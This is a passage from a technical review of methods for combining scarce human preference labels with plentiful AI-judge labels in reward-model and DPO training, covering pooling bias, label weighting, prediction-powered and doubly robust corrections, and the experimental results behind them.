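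expected squared error = (m / (n + m))² × B² + d / (n + m)

Here B is the distance between the two sources' true averages, and d is the number of quantities to estimate, each with a variance of 1. As m grows, the variance term on the right goes to zero and the bias term goes to B².

In the concise-answer example, 100 human labels alone give an unbiased estimate of the 70% preference, with a typical random error of 4.6 percentage points. Adding 900 AI labels reduces the random error to 1.5 points but makes the estimate 27 points too low on average. With 9,900 AI labels, the random error is 0.5 points and the estimate is almost 30 points too low on average.

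If the judge were off by only one point, adding 900 AI labels would reduce the total error from 4.6 points to 1.7. Jain and colleagues' formula implies that pooling gives a more accurate estimate than human labels alone when B² is less than d/n + d/m. With 100 human and 900 AI labels, pooling helps if the judge's bias is below about 4.8 points. With 1,000 human and 9,000 AI labels, the limit is about 1.5 points. The human share is 10% in both cases, but the judge needs to be more accurate when there are more human labels, so a developer can't tell from the ratio alone whether pooling helps.

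*Beyond Real Data* (Shidani, Farghly and colleagues, 2025) finds a similar trade-off when synthetic examples supplement real ones. Its theory predicts that error follows a U-shaped curve as the share of synthetic data grows, and that the best ratio depends on the distance between the real and synthetic distributions. If the distributions are identical, more synthetic data is always better. Otherwise, in one version of the theory, doubling the real data raises the best amount of synthetic data by only about 70%, so the best ratio shifts towards real data as the real dataset grows. Experiments on photographs and brain scans confirmed the general pattern, but the paper didn't test preference labels.

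### Weighting human labels changes the ratio

A developer who can't afford more human labels can make each one count for more in the loss. If every human label has weight w and every AI label has weight 1, the reward model learns the same probability as it would from unweighted labels with a human share of

wh / (wh + 1 − h)

If 10% of the labels are human and each has five times the weight of an AI label, the effective human share is 0.5 / 1.4, or 36%. That is just above the 33% threshold in the concise-answer example.

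Unequal weights reduce precision, because a few labels determine much of the result. Survey statisticians measure this with Kish's effective sample size, which *weightflow* (2026) uses as a diagnostic. It equals the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For 100 human labels with weight 5 and 900 AI labels with weight 1, it is 1,400² / 3,400, or about 576, so the 1,000 labels carry roughly as much information as 576 equally weighted ones.

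The figure is approximate because Kish's formula assumes that the weights are uncorrelated with the outcome. *balance* (2023), a paper on another survey-weighting package, notes this assumption. Here the heavily weighted labels favour the concise answer more often. Calculated directly, the variance is about 13% below the formula's value.

A larger effective sample isn't always better. The table shows estimates of how often a random set of 1,000 labels, all on concise-answer pairs, would teach a reward model the right order.

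| Weight of each human label | Effective human share | Average learned preference for the concise answer | Effective sample size | Chance of learning the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 43% | 1,000 | Under 0.1% |
| 5 | 36% | 51% | 576 | About 64% |
| 9 | 50% | 55% | 360 | About 98% |
| AI labels left out | 100% | 70% | 100 | Over 99.9% |

A weight of 5 raises the share only slightly past the threshold, so chance would still often reverse the order. On these pairs, the 100 human labels do best alone. But on pairs where the judge matches people, leaving out the AI labels would waste 900 good labels, so no single weight for the whole dataset is best for both kinds of pair.

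Jain and colleagues show that in their averaging problem, the ideal weighting always beats using real data alone, however poor the surrogate data, though the gain can be tiny. With the 30-point bias, the ideal weighting gives the 900 AI labels about 2% of the total weight and lowers the squared error by about 2%. With a one-point bias, both figures are 86%.

They also tested weighting on real data by training a classifier of film reviews from one website with surrogate reviews from another. Adding surrogate reviews could make the classifier worse without weighting, but with the best weight, adding more kept improving it. They found that a developer can choose a nearly optimal weight by testing candidate weights on held-out real data, which requires reserving some human labels for validation. Weighting only trades bias against variance, whereas some estimators use human labels to measure the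 judge's bias and subtract it.

### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that the reward model has enough capacity to learn a separate preference for each kind of pair. A more limited model might learn one general bonus for length. The judge's bias on cooking questions could then affect medical questions too, even if people labelled all the medical pairs. Human labels on one topic could also correct the bias on another.

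A reward model gives each response a single score, so even one with unlimited capacity may not fit every pair. Suppose people prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they prefer A to C 98.8% of the time. If random errors reverse 20% of the labels, these rates fall to 74%, 74% and 79%. But scores that fit the first two rates imply 89% for the third, so the model cannot fit all three.

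*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that, with unlimited data on random pairs, the compromise scores rank responses by Borda count, the average probability of beating the alternatives. If the pooled labels favour A over B 55% of the time, A over C 50% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, B scores higher than A despite losing to it directly. Random errors at a constant rate preserve the ranking, because they shrink every average towards 50% by the same factor. The human share needed to correct a biased judge now depends on the gap between two responses' average win rates. Suppose A has the higher average among human labels, B has the higher average among AI labels, and the human share is the same on every pair. A then ranks above B only if the human share exceeds the gap in the AI labels divided by the sum of the gaps in the AI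 and human labels.

The formula also assumes that people and the judge label the same kinds of pairs. In Constitutional AI they didn't, and h was zero for harmlessness. The share that matters is the human share within each kind of pair. In the earlier example with 10,000 pairs, spreading the 1,000 human labels evenly gives every topic a 10% share, which is too low to correct the concise-answer bias. Using them all on safety prompts gives a 50% share there, enough to correct a bias of that size, but leaves the other topics with no human labels. The responses can also differ between the human-labelled and judge-labelled pairs. Xia and colleagues consider human labels from an older dataset, with responses from a different model, and reweight those pairs to resemble the ones the judge labelled.

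Finally, the calculation treats p as a single human target, but different groups of people can have different targets. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement of only about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. If the researchers' preferences are the target, the crowdworkers' labels are biased too, and using only human labels doesn't remove that bias.

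Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models trained on human labels that followed two different instructions. In the Anthropic dataset they used, annotators judged half the comparisons on helpfulness and the other half on harmlessness. On jailbreak prompts, the model trained only on helpfulness labels preferred a harmful response to a safe one 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the model trained only on harmlessness labels and 25.1% for the model trained on both. The combined model was also less accurate on helpfulness than the helpfulness-only model (68.2% versus 72.6%). Although all the labels came from people, pooling them produced a model that followed neither instruction as well as a model trained on that instruction alone.

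## Using human labels to correct AI labels: estimators and simulated tests

Pooling uses each human label as one more training example. If the AI judge labels the same pair, the developer can also use the human label to see how much the judge's labels differ from people's. Several methods measure the judge's error on the human-labelled pairs and subtract it when training on the much larger AI-labelled set.

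### Measuring the judge's error and subtracting it

In the concise-answer example, people prefer the concise answer 70% of the time and the judge prefers it 40% of the time. Suppose the developer has 100 human-labelled pairs and 900 pairs that only the judge has labelled. The developer runs the judge on the 100 human-labelled pairs too, which costs less than a dollar at current prices. On those pairs, the judge chooses the concise answer 30 percentage points less often than people do. The developer adds 30 points to the judge's 40% on the other 900 pairs and gets 70%. Real samples would give slightly different numbers, but the estimate is right on average however biased the judge is.

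Training can apply the same correction to the loss. The prediction-powered loss is

loss = L(human) + λ × [L(AI, large set) − L(AI, human-labelled pairs)]

Each L is an average loss. The first uses the human labels, and the two in brackets use the judge's labels on the two sets of pairs. If both sets are random samples from the same source, the terms in brackets cancel on average, so the combined loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on human labels for any λ. The AI labels have no effect when λ = 0. Setting λ = 1 gives the original form of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023 for computing confidence intervals. Xia and colleagues trace the idea back to estimators that survey statisticians used in the 1970s.

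*Doubly Robust Self-Training* (2023) starts from pooling and reaches nearly the same formula. The pooled loss equals the loss on the judge's labels for every pair, minus the judge-label loss on the human-labelled pairs, plus the human-label loss on those same pairs. With n human-labelled pairs and N others, pooling weights each subtracted and added loss by 1/(n + N), while the doubly robust loss weights them by 1/n. With 100 human-labelled pairs and 900 others, this makes the correction ten times as strong, which is enough to remove the bias. The result is the prediction-powered loss with λ = N/(n + N).

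Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, show that this correction amounts to changing the labels. Pairs without a human label keep the judge's label. On the others, the training target becomes

judge's label + (n + N)/n × (human label − judge's label)

Suppose the judge gives the concise answer a soft label of 0.4 and a tenth of the pairs have human labels. On those pairs, the target is 6.4 when the person chose the concise answer and −3.6 when they didn't. If 70% of people choose it, these targets average 3.4, and the average over all pairs is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 3.4 = 0.70.

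With targets outside the range from 0 to 1, a reward model flexible enough to memorise individual pairs could push their scores apart without limit. The gradient from an ordinary label shrinks as the model comes to agree with it, but the gradient from a target of 6.4 has a magnitude of at least 5.4, however large the score difference becomes. Pham and colleagues avoid this unlimited growth in their convergence proof by assuming bounded score differences and a limited class of models. A large network would need some other restraint, such as a short training run.

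The correction also depends on where the developer places the human labels. If they are all on safety prompts, the developer measures the judge's error on safety prompts and applies it to cooking prompts too. Pham and colleagues' theorem allows the chance of a human label to vary between pairs if the developer knows or can estimate that chance and weights each correction by the inverse of the chance. Because the chance can't be zero for any pair, a developer can concentrate human labels on safety prompts but still has to buy some for cooking prompts.

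The judge also shouldn't have learned from the human labels the developer uses to check it. Otherwise its error on those pairs will look smaller than its error on new ones, and the correction will be too weak. When Pham and colleagues used the model being trained as its own judge, correction helped less than it did with an outside judge. Commercial judges could have a similar problem with public preference datasets, which may well be in their training data.

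### How much the AI labels can add

An unbiased correction may still be too noisy to be useful. In the concise-answer example, a person and the judge agree on 46% of pairs, as often as they would by chance. The judge's choice on a pair therefore doesn't help predict a person's, so the best λ is zero. With 100 human labels and 900 AI-labelled pairs, the full correction raises the typical error from 4.6 points for the human labels alone to 6.9, because it adds the judge's random variation to people's.

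The correction helps more when the judge tracks people's preferences from pair to pair. Suppose people prefer the longer response in 50% of pairs, the judge prefers it in 60%, and they agree on 80% of pairs. With 100 human-labelled pairs and 9,900 labelled only by the judge, human labels alone give a typical error of 5.0 points. The correction reduces this to 4.4 points with λ = 1 and to 4.0 points with the best λ (0.62), which is as precise as using about 159 human labels. Pooling the human and judge labels gives an error of 9.9 points, nearly all of it bias.

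With 900 AI-labelled pairs instead of 9,900, the human share would rise from 1% to 10%, but the best corrected error would be almost unchanged at 4.1 points. After correction, the error depends much more on the number of human labels than on their share.

Frankel and colleagues give the general limit. An unbiased correction can't reduce the variance of the training gradient (the direction and size of each update) below S/n, where

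S = σ² − C²/σ_f²

Here σ² is the variance of the gradient from one human label, σ_f² is the variance of the gradient from one AI label, and C is their covariance on the same pair. S is σ² times one minus the squared correlation between the two gradients, so even unlimited AI labels can't remove the noise in people's choices that the judge doesn't predict. Frankel and colleagues also cite a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

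The best λ depends on the judge, and developers usually don't know it. Shoham, Dorfman and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning*, derive

λ = 1/(1 + n/N) × σ²/(σ² + σ_e²)

where σ_e² is the variance of the gradient error that the judge's labels cause. This value minimises an upper bound on the variance, so it can differ from the exact optimum. If σ_e² is a quarter of σ² and there are 99 AI-labelled pairs for every human-labelled one, λ should be about 0.79.

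The PP-SSL method adjusts λ during training because neither variance is known in advance. At each step, it changes λ in the direction that would have made the corrected gradient shorter. The corrected gradient has the same expected value for every λ, so any reduction in its average squared length comes from less noise.

### ABC-Align leaves some of the bias in

The unbiased methods always give the human labels their full weight, even when there are few of them and the judge is nearly right. ABC-Align, Frankel and colleagues' method, relaxes this. Its gradient is

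a × G(human) + b × G(AI, large set) + (1 − a − b) × G(AI, human-labelled pairs)

Let B be the difference between the expected gradients under the judge's labels and under human labels. The remaining bias is (1 − a)B, and changing b affects only the noise.

Pooling is the case where a = n/(n + N) and b = N/(n + N). With a 5% human share, a is 0.05 and 95% of the judge's bias remains, as the pooled-probability formula implies.

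The table applies the formula to the length example, with 100 human-labelled pairs and 9,900 others. It assumes that the model has to learn only how often people prefer the longer response. The values of a and b for the tuned methods are the ideal ones, which a real training run would have to estimate.

| Method | a | b | Judge's bias remaining | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
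| Human labels only | 1 | 0 | None | 5.0 |
| Pooling | 0.01 | 0.99 | 99% | 9.9 |
| Pooling with the best weights | 0.80 | 0.20 | 20% | 4.5 |
| Doubly robust | 1 | 0.99 | None | 4.4 |
| PP-SSL | 1 | 0.62 | None | 4.0 |
| ABC-Align | 0.87 | 0.67 | 13% | 3.7 |

When AI labels are very plentiful, the best value of a is

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

and the expected squared error is a × S/n. Suppose B² = 0.04, S = 1 and n = 50. Then S/n is 0.020, a is 0.67 and the squared error is 0.013, compared with 0.020 for the best unbiased method. Pooling these 50 human labels with 950 AI labels would leave a squared bias of 0.036 before counting any noise.

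ABC-Align's advantage shrinks as the number of human labels grows. With 500 human labels, a rises to 0.95 and the squared error only falls from 0.0020 to 0.0019. The proportional reduction in error is 1 − a, which is also the fraction of the bias that remains, so the method helps most when it leaves most of the bias in. The formula also treats squared bias and variance as equally harmful, so a developer who particularly wants to avoid a preference for long responses might choose a higher a than it recommends.

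Finding *a* during training is harder than finding λ because changing *a* shifts the expected gradient as well as the noise, so a shorter gradient isn't necessarily more accurate. ABC-Align splits the human-labelled pairs in each batch in half and uses the two halves to estimate how far the judge's bias points along the true gradient. It then removes the effect of that overlap on the gradient's length before adjusting *a* and *b*.

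In this theory, every training batch contains n new human labels. In practice, a small human-labelled set has to be reused. Frankel and colleagues' reward model experiment uses batches of 16 human-labelled and 128 AI-labelled pairs. If humans labelled 1% of nearly 80,000 pairs, one pass through the AI-labelled set would use each human label about 12 times. The formula doesn't account for the overfitting this reuse could cause.

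### Reward models trained with simulated judges

Frankel and colleagues first tested ABC-Align on an artificial task in which the true reward is a weighted sum of 20 features. They used 50 human-labelled pairs and 5,000 AI-labelled pairs, and simulated a biased judge by shifting the weights. ABC-Align nearly matched training on AI labels alone when the judge was accurate, and its accuracy declined smoothly as the bias grew. However, the bias was always fairly mild. The true weight vector typically has a length of about 4.4 and the largest shift has a length of 1, so even the most biased judge would choose the truly better response about 93% of the time.

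A more realistic test used Skywork-80K, a public preference dataset. The team kept the recorded preference as the "human" label on 1%, 5% or 10% of the pairs. On the rest, they simulated an AI judge by randomly reversing 5%, 10% or 20% of the recorded preferences. They trained only the layer that outputs the score, on top of a frozen 3-billion-parameter language model, and measured accuracy on 2,000 held-out pairs.

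ABC-Align had the highest accuracy in all nine combinations. With 1% human labels and 20% reversals, it reached 77%, against 70% for PP-SSL and 64% for human labels alone. With 5% reversals, ABC-Align using 1% human labels was more accurate than human-only training using 10%. Pooling was competitive with PP-SSL at 5% reversals but became less accurate than PP-SSL as reversals increased.

ABC-Align beat pooling by a surprisingly large margin. By Chowdhury and colleagues' formula for random errors, nearly 80,000 labels with 20% reversed are about as useful as 28,000 clean ones, so pooling should have been hard to beat. The gap may partly reflect how quickly each method learns, since all of them had the same number of updates.

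Another comparison, with 5% human labels and 10% reversals, suggests a much simpler method could do as well. The team tried a range of fixed values with a + b = 1, which is pooling with different weights. Accuracy peaked at about 69% when the human labels had around 20% of the total weight, so each counted almost five times as much as an AI label. ABC-Align's automatic tuning reached 68%, PP-SSL's reached 64%, and the best fixed λ for PP-SSL gave about 67%. Finding the best fixed weight takes several training runs, so automatic tuning still has an advantage. But for random errors like these, most of the benefit seems to come from giving human labels more weight.

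The 68% is also hard to reconcile with the main results, where ABC-Align reached 77% with a fifth as many human labels and twice as many reversals.

Random reversals are the easy case because they aren't a systematic bias, so Frankel and colleagues replaced them with the choices of actual reward models. These models' disagreements with the recorded labels were concentrated on features such as length and formatting. Human labels made up 5% of the total.

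| Judge | Agreement with recorded labels | Human labels only | Pooling | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B reward model | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B reward model | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2-large reward model | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained model with random scores | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Pooling still helped slightly when the judge's agreement rate was 74%, despite the judge's systematic errors. Once the rate dropped to 66%, pooling did worse than training on human labels alone. The model trained only on human labels was also 66% accurate, so the judge was no better than that model.

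The bottom row is strange because ABC-Align reached 71% accuracy with a judge at chance level, which should be of no use. PP-SSL's 66% is what the theory predicts. Frankel and colleagues explain that ABC-Align shifts back towards human-only training when the judge is poor, but that would also give about 66%. Sampling error on 2,000 test pairs is only about one point, so it is unlikely to explain the gap. The useless labels may have acted as regularisation, limiting how closely the model fitted a few thousand human labels. The same effect could account for some of ABC-Align's lead in the other rows. Comparing ABC-Align with a well-regularised model trained on human labels alone would test this.

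ABC-Align also did better with the 74% judge than with the 82% one, which the theory doesn't predict. The 82% judge is itself a reward model and was more accurate on this test than any of the models trained with its labels, so a developer who had it could use it directly. The frozen language model probably limits how well any of these methods can do, so the gains may not carry over to reward models with all their layers trained.

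The method also did best in a DPO experiment that trained the whole language model. The experiment used about 60,000 pairs from another dataset, UltraFeedback, with 10% of the simulated judge's labels reversed.

| Human share | Human labels only | Pooling | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 67% | 69% | 72% |
| 10% | 66% | 68% | 71% | Highest of the four |
| 30% | 68% | 70% | 72% | 75% |

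ABC-Align with 5% human labels did better than human-only training with 30%. But the judge's errors were again random, so this is little evidence about whether ABC-Align can correct a systematic bias.

The "human" labels in both datasets also may not all have come from people. UltraFeedback is best known for preferences derived from GPT-4's ratings, and Skywork-80K probably includes many AI-labelled or constructed pairs. If so, these experiments test whether a small set of trusted labels can correct a larger, noisier set, but the trusted labels lack the disagreement found among people. More disagreement would increase S, so the developer would need more human labels for the same precision.

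### When the human labels come from older responses

The prediction-powered loss assumes that the human-labelled and AI-labelled pairs come from the same source. But developers often have human labels on responses from an older model and want to correct a judge on responses from a new one. The judge may make different mistakes on the two sets of responses.

Xia and colleagues' debiased DPO (DB-DPO) addresses this by weighting the correction. It trains on the AI labels and subtracts the judge's excess loss on the human-labelled pairs, as the prediction-powered loss does with λ = 1. Each human-labelled pair has a density-ratio weight:

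weight = (new model's probability of response 1 / old model's) × (new model's probability of response 2 / old model's)

If the new model is three times as likely to write one response and half as likely to write the other, the judge's error on that pair gets a weight of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. When the probabilities are unknown, a classifier trained to distinguish the two sets can estimate the weight. If it was trained on equal numbers of pairs from each set and gives a pair a 60% chance of coming from the new model, the weight is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5.

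If the new model writes in a style that the old one never used, weighting can't correct any errors the judge makes on that style, because no human-labelled pair includes it. The method also assumes that both sets have the same distribution of prompts.

Xia and colleagues derive an upper bound on how much reward DB-DPO loses compared with ideal training. The term that comes from having few human labels depends on the judge's rate of disagreement with people divided by n, the number of human labels. Halving the disagreement rate therefore halves the number of human labels needed to keep that term the same.

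Their other method, debiased identity preference optimisation (DIPO), doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model. It estimates how often a response from the model in training would beat one from the starting model. The judge compares fresh responses at every step, and DIPO subtracts the judge's weighted error on the human-labelled pairs. A variant, DIPO+, adds an estimate from human labels alone. At its default setting, DIPO+ also halves the effective penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the extra use of human labels may not explain all of its advantage over DIPO.

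The team tested these methods on three tasks, giving the judge a different artificial bias in each. In film review completion, it favoured the response listed first. In summarisation, it favoured longer responses, and in dialogue, it favoured responses to which it assigned a higher probability. The judges agreed with the target labels on only 63% to 67% of pairs. Good current judges agree with people around 80% of the time, so the correction had unusually large errors to fix in these experiments.

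For summaries and dialogue, the target labels came from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 instead of people. Haiku also judged the trained models, as did OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which had no part in training. The table shows how often each model's summary beat a reference summary, judged first by Haiku and then by GPT-6 Luna. The experiment used 14,764 prompts, so 5% is about 740 target labels and 30% is about 4,430.

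| Method | 5% target labels | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with pooling | 67.1% / 69.5% | 67.9% / 70.3% | 71.8% / 71.9% | 72.5% / 72.9% |
| DB-DPO | 69.5% / 69.9% | 73.4% / 72.5% | 74.6% / 74.1% | 76.3% / 74.8% |
| IPO with pooling | 65.4% / 67.3% | 65.5% / 66.3% | 65.6% / 67.7% | 67.9% / 68.8% |
| DIPO | 69.0% / 68.2% | 69.1% / 65.9% | 69.8% / 67.0% | 68.2% / 63.5% |
| DIPO+ | 72.0% / 71.6% | 75.2% / 72.3% | 75.8% / 72.2% | 76.6% / 71.9% |

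DIPO builds on IPO, which has no correction. Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.2 points, which covers the choice of test prompts but not variation between training runs.

DB-DPO did better than pooling at every share of target labels. With 10% target labels, it performed about as well as pooling did with 30%. Its gain over pooling at 5% was 2.4 points under Haiku and 0.4 points under GPT, and the GPT gain is well within the margin of error. DPO trained entirely on target labels won 81.6% of comparisons under Haiku and 77.2% under GPT. At a 20% share, DB-DPO closed 29% of the gap between pooling and training entirely on target labels under Haiku, and 41% under GPT.

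DIPO was less reliable. Under GPT, it scored worse than pooling at three of the four shares, by more than five points at 30%. DIPO+ improved steadily under Haiku as target labels increased, but stayed around 72% under GPT.

The density-ratio weights raised the win rates of all three methods under both evaluators by 0.5 to 1.9 points, compared with setting the classifier's weights to one. The consistency is encouraging, but several gains are smaller than the margin of error. DIPO limits its weights to between 0.8 and 1.25, and a wider range of about 0.7 to 1.43 gave worse results. Such tight limits reduce noise but prevent the weights from fully correcting for large differences between the old and new responses.

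Correction also helped DPO on the other tasks. The win rate rose from 83.1% to 86.8% on film reviews, where a sentiment classifier took the place of people. In dialogue, it rose from 57.0% to 59.7% under Haiku and from 53.8% to 55.4% under GPT, with margins of about 1.9 points.

Using Claude as the target let the team produce as many target labels as it needed for the comparison with clean training, but a single model is probably much more consistent than a group of annotators. The results show that DB-DPO can move a model from a biased judge's preferences towards Haiku's, and that some of the improvement carries over to GPT. How many labels it would take to move a model towards human preferences remains untested.

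### Real human labels for image generators

Pham and colleagues tested correction with real human labels and a real AI judge, though on images. Their method, DeDPO, applies the doubly robust loss to DPO for image generators. From each of two human preference datasets, Pick-a-Pic and HPDv2, they took 5,000 pairs, kept the human labels for 1,250 and had the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL label the other 3,750. The model's labels matched the human labels on about 83% of the Pick-a-Pic pairs and 93% of the HPDv2 pairs.

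The table gives the average PickScore, an automatic measure trained on people's choices between images. The standard deviation across 15 random seeds was below 0.02 in every case.

| Dataset | Image generator | 1,250 human labels only | Pooling | DeDPO | 5,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 21.76 | 21.71 | 21.91 | 21.88 |
| Pick-a-Pic | SDXL | 22.57 | 22.61 | 22.83 | 22.84 |
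| HPDv2 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 21.61 | 21.69 | 21.71 | 21.61 |
| HPDv2 | SDXL | 22.48 | 22.52 | 22.55 | 22.53 |

On Pick-a-Pic, DeDPO roughly matched training with four times as many human labels. It gained much less over pooling on HPDv2, where the judge made fewer errors for it to correct. In one case, pooling was slightly worse than using the human labels alone, even with an 83% agreement rate.

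About 20 people also judged around 800 pairs of images for each comparison of two models, without knowing which model had made which image. Excluding ties, they preferred DeDPO's images to those from pooling 54.1% of the time overall and 57.3% of the time on visual quality. They preferred the model trained on 5,000 human labels to DeDPO 54.0% of the time overall. So the correction helped, but it left a gap to full human labelling that PickScore mostly didn't capture.

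Pham and colleagues used PickScore to select the 5,000 clearest training pairs, which may have exaggerated the PickScore results. When they drew pairs at random from Pick-a-Pic instead, DeDPO's PickScore advantage over pooling on Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell from 0.20 to 0.06. However, its advantage on ImageReward, another automatic measure, grew, so the selection can't account for the whole effect.

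The experiments also included random labels, which matched people's choices only half the time. With these, DeDPO scored 21.65 and pooling scored 21.56, both below the 21.76 from human labels alone. The variance calculation predicts this for a method that can't reduce λ when the judge is useless. These scores also make ABC-Align's gain from a chance-level judge look more doubtful. CLIP, an older model that matches images to text, also agreed with people about half the time, yet DeDPO did nearly as well with it as with Qwen2.5-VL, so the agreement rate alone is evidently a poor guide to how well a judge's labels can be corrected.

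The team varied the human share in two ways. With the total fixed at 5,000 pairs, DeDPO scored higher than pooling at every tested number of human labels from 100 to 1,250, and its lead grew with more human labels. The team then fixed the human labels at 1,250 and increased the AI-labelled set to 98,800 pairs, reducing the human share to about 1%. Pooling did best with 8,800 AI-labelled pairs and then declined. DeDPO improved slightly up to 38,800 and then declined less than pooling did. The decline isn't due only to the ratio, because the added pairs ranked progressively lower on PickScore, and even training on human labels alone got worse as they were included.

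At a 50% human share, DeDPO scored 21.85 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and pooling scored 21.70. Both scores are slightly lower than at 25%, and DeDPO's drop is several times the variation between seeds in the main experiment. Doubling the number of human labels should have helped both methods, so something other than the ratio probably changed between the two experiments, and comparing them can't show which share is best.

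## Experiments that mix real human labels with real AI labels

Most of the text experiments on correction methods used simulated judges or used AI models in place of people. Fewer studies have combined people's votes with a real AI judge's labels. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison. The team includes researchers at the voting website Arena.

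### The same pairs, labelled by users and by Gemini

The team took 155,577 Arena votes on single-turn conversations, leaving out ties. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then labelled the same pairs of answers. The team told it to name one winner, judging from the user's perspective and considering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and, where it mattered, creativity. Gemini picked the same answer as the Arena user 68% of the time.

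Driss and colleagues trained one reward model on 45,000 of the human labels, one on Gemini's labels for 110,000 other pairs, and one on both sets combined, 29% of which were human labels. Each reward model started from a small version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 0.5 billion parameters. The test set, Expert, contained 547 other Arena pairs with sophisticated, specialised prompts, again labelled by users. They scored each model by its average Bradley-Terry loss on those pairs, where lower is better.

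With every label weighted equally, the human labels alone gave the lowest loss, the mixture came second, and the AI labels alone did poorly. The team then learned a separate weight for each training label. This brought the loss from the AI labels alone much closer to the loss from the human labels, and the mixture now had the lowest loss of all.

The reward model trained on the unweighted mixture wasn't necessarily worse at picking the better answer. Suppose 70% of people prefer response A in every pair, and Gemini's labels are human labels with 32% reversed at random. With unlimited data, reward models trained on the human labels, the mixture and the AI labels would all score A higher. Their test losses would still be 0.611, 0.629 and 0.645 respectively, because random label errors shrink the difference between the two responses' scores.

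The losses would rank in the same order if Gemini instead picked A every time. It would agree with 70% of the votes, close to the observed rate, but its unanimous labels would make the reward model overconfident. We therefore can't use the agreement rate and the ranking of the losses to determine which kind of mistake Gemini makes.

The team also built a mixture of 77,000 human and 77,000 AI labels to compare the two sources at equal size. They plot its loss curves but draw no separate conclusion about it. If Gemini's errors were random, this mixture would be equivalent to about 71,000 human labels under Chowdhury and colleagues' formula, fewer than the 77,000 it contains. The mixture of 45,000 human and 110,000 AI labels would be equivalent to about 46,000 human labels, so the AI labels would add almost nothing.

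If the labels are weighted, the best weight for an AI label with random errors at this rate is 0.36 times that of a human one. The equal-size mixture would then be worth about 87,000 human labels, a gain of 13% over the human labels alone. The other mixture would be worth about 59,000, a gain of 32%, so good weights should matter more when AI labels greatly outnumber human ones.

### How the weights are learned

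Driss and colleagues learn the weights from a small trusted target set. In the Gemini experiment, this was 3,000 Expert pairs with human votes, separate from the 547 test pairs. The method works as follows:

1. Give every training label a weight of 1.
2. Train the reward model on one segment of the training data, typically 5% to 10% of a full pass, multiplying each pair's loss by its weight.
3. Measure the reward model's loss on the target set.
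4. Work back through all the training steps in the segment to calculate how slightly raising each weight would have changed the target loss. This derivative is called a metagradient.
5. Lower the weights that made the target loss worse and raise those that improved it, without letting any go below zero.
6. Continue with the next segment. After a full pass, reset the reward model, keep the weights and start again.

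A further 100 pairs determine when to stop.

The calculation is simplest for a segment with a single training step. If the learning rate is η, the metagradient for example i is

−η × (gᵢ · G)

where gᵢ is the gradient of that example's own loss and G is the gradient of the target loss after the step. The product gᵢ · G is positive when learning from the example also improves the model on the target set, and the example's weight then goes up.

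Suppose Gemini labels a long answer to a cooking question as better, while the people who labelled the target set usually prefer concise ones. Training on Gemini's label raises the scores of long answers and makes the target loss worse, so the method gives that label less weight. It gives more weight to a Gemini label that favours a concise answer, and it doesn't require a record of who supplied either label.

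Earlier methods often differentiated through only one or a few training steps. Driss and colleagues found that such short segments significantly harmed performance, which may explain some of the disappointing results in earlier work on reweighting. Longer segments also capture how an early example affects what the model learns later, but they require considerable compute. On 77,000 human labels, weighting took 58 GPU-hours to reach a loss that none of the tested methods using less compute could match.

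In a separate test, the team added 10,000 labels that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users. This worsened the results of ordinary training, especially when there were few human labels. Learned weights restored performance in almost every case, and the method gave the flagged labels less weight as it ran. There is no similar breakdown for Gemini's labels, so we don't know how much of the final mixture's weight went to human labels.

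The Gemini experiment supports only limited conclusions. The weighted "AI labels only" model still depended on 3,000 human labels through its weights. The test set had only 547 pairs, so an accuracy measured on it would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, and small differences in loss are also uncertain. The weights can also overfit the target set. In the mixed run, the target and test losses didn't change in quite the same way, and in a run on all 155,577 human labels, the test loss fell for a few updates and then rose.

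The comparison also lacks a simple baseline that gives every human label one fixed weight and every AI label another. In Frankel and colleagues' simulations, a well-chosen fixed weight did about as well as their automatic method, ABC-Align. A fixed weight might achieve much of the gain here too, with far fewer resources.

The weights seem to carry over to larger models. The team learned them with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, then used them to train models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all of which beat unweighted training. One version replaced the individual weights with a formula that calculates each pair's weight from numerical representations of the prompt and its two responses. The formula has 4,609 parameters regardless of the dataset's size, and it also worked on pairs that weren't used to train it. These tests used at least 45,000 Arena labels plus 5,000 science, mathematics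 and coding pairs. The team also tried reusing weights on a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on Gemini's labels.

### Should trusted pairs train the model or guide the weights?

A developer with a few thousand trusted pairs could train on them directly or use them as the target set. Driss and colleagues compared these options on STEM, a collection of science, mathematics and coding pairs. Qualified annotators labeled some of the pairs, and others were labeled according to which solution was mathematically correct.

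Arena votes transferred poorly to the STEM test set. A reward model trained on all 155,577 votes had a loss of 0.663 there, compared with 0.693 for always predicting 50%. Weights learned from STEM pairs reduced the loss to 0.557. Both sets of training labels were human, so the problem was that Arena's users and STEM's annotators labelled different material by different standards.

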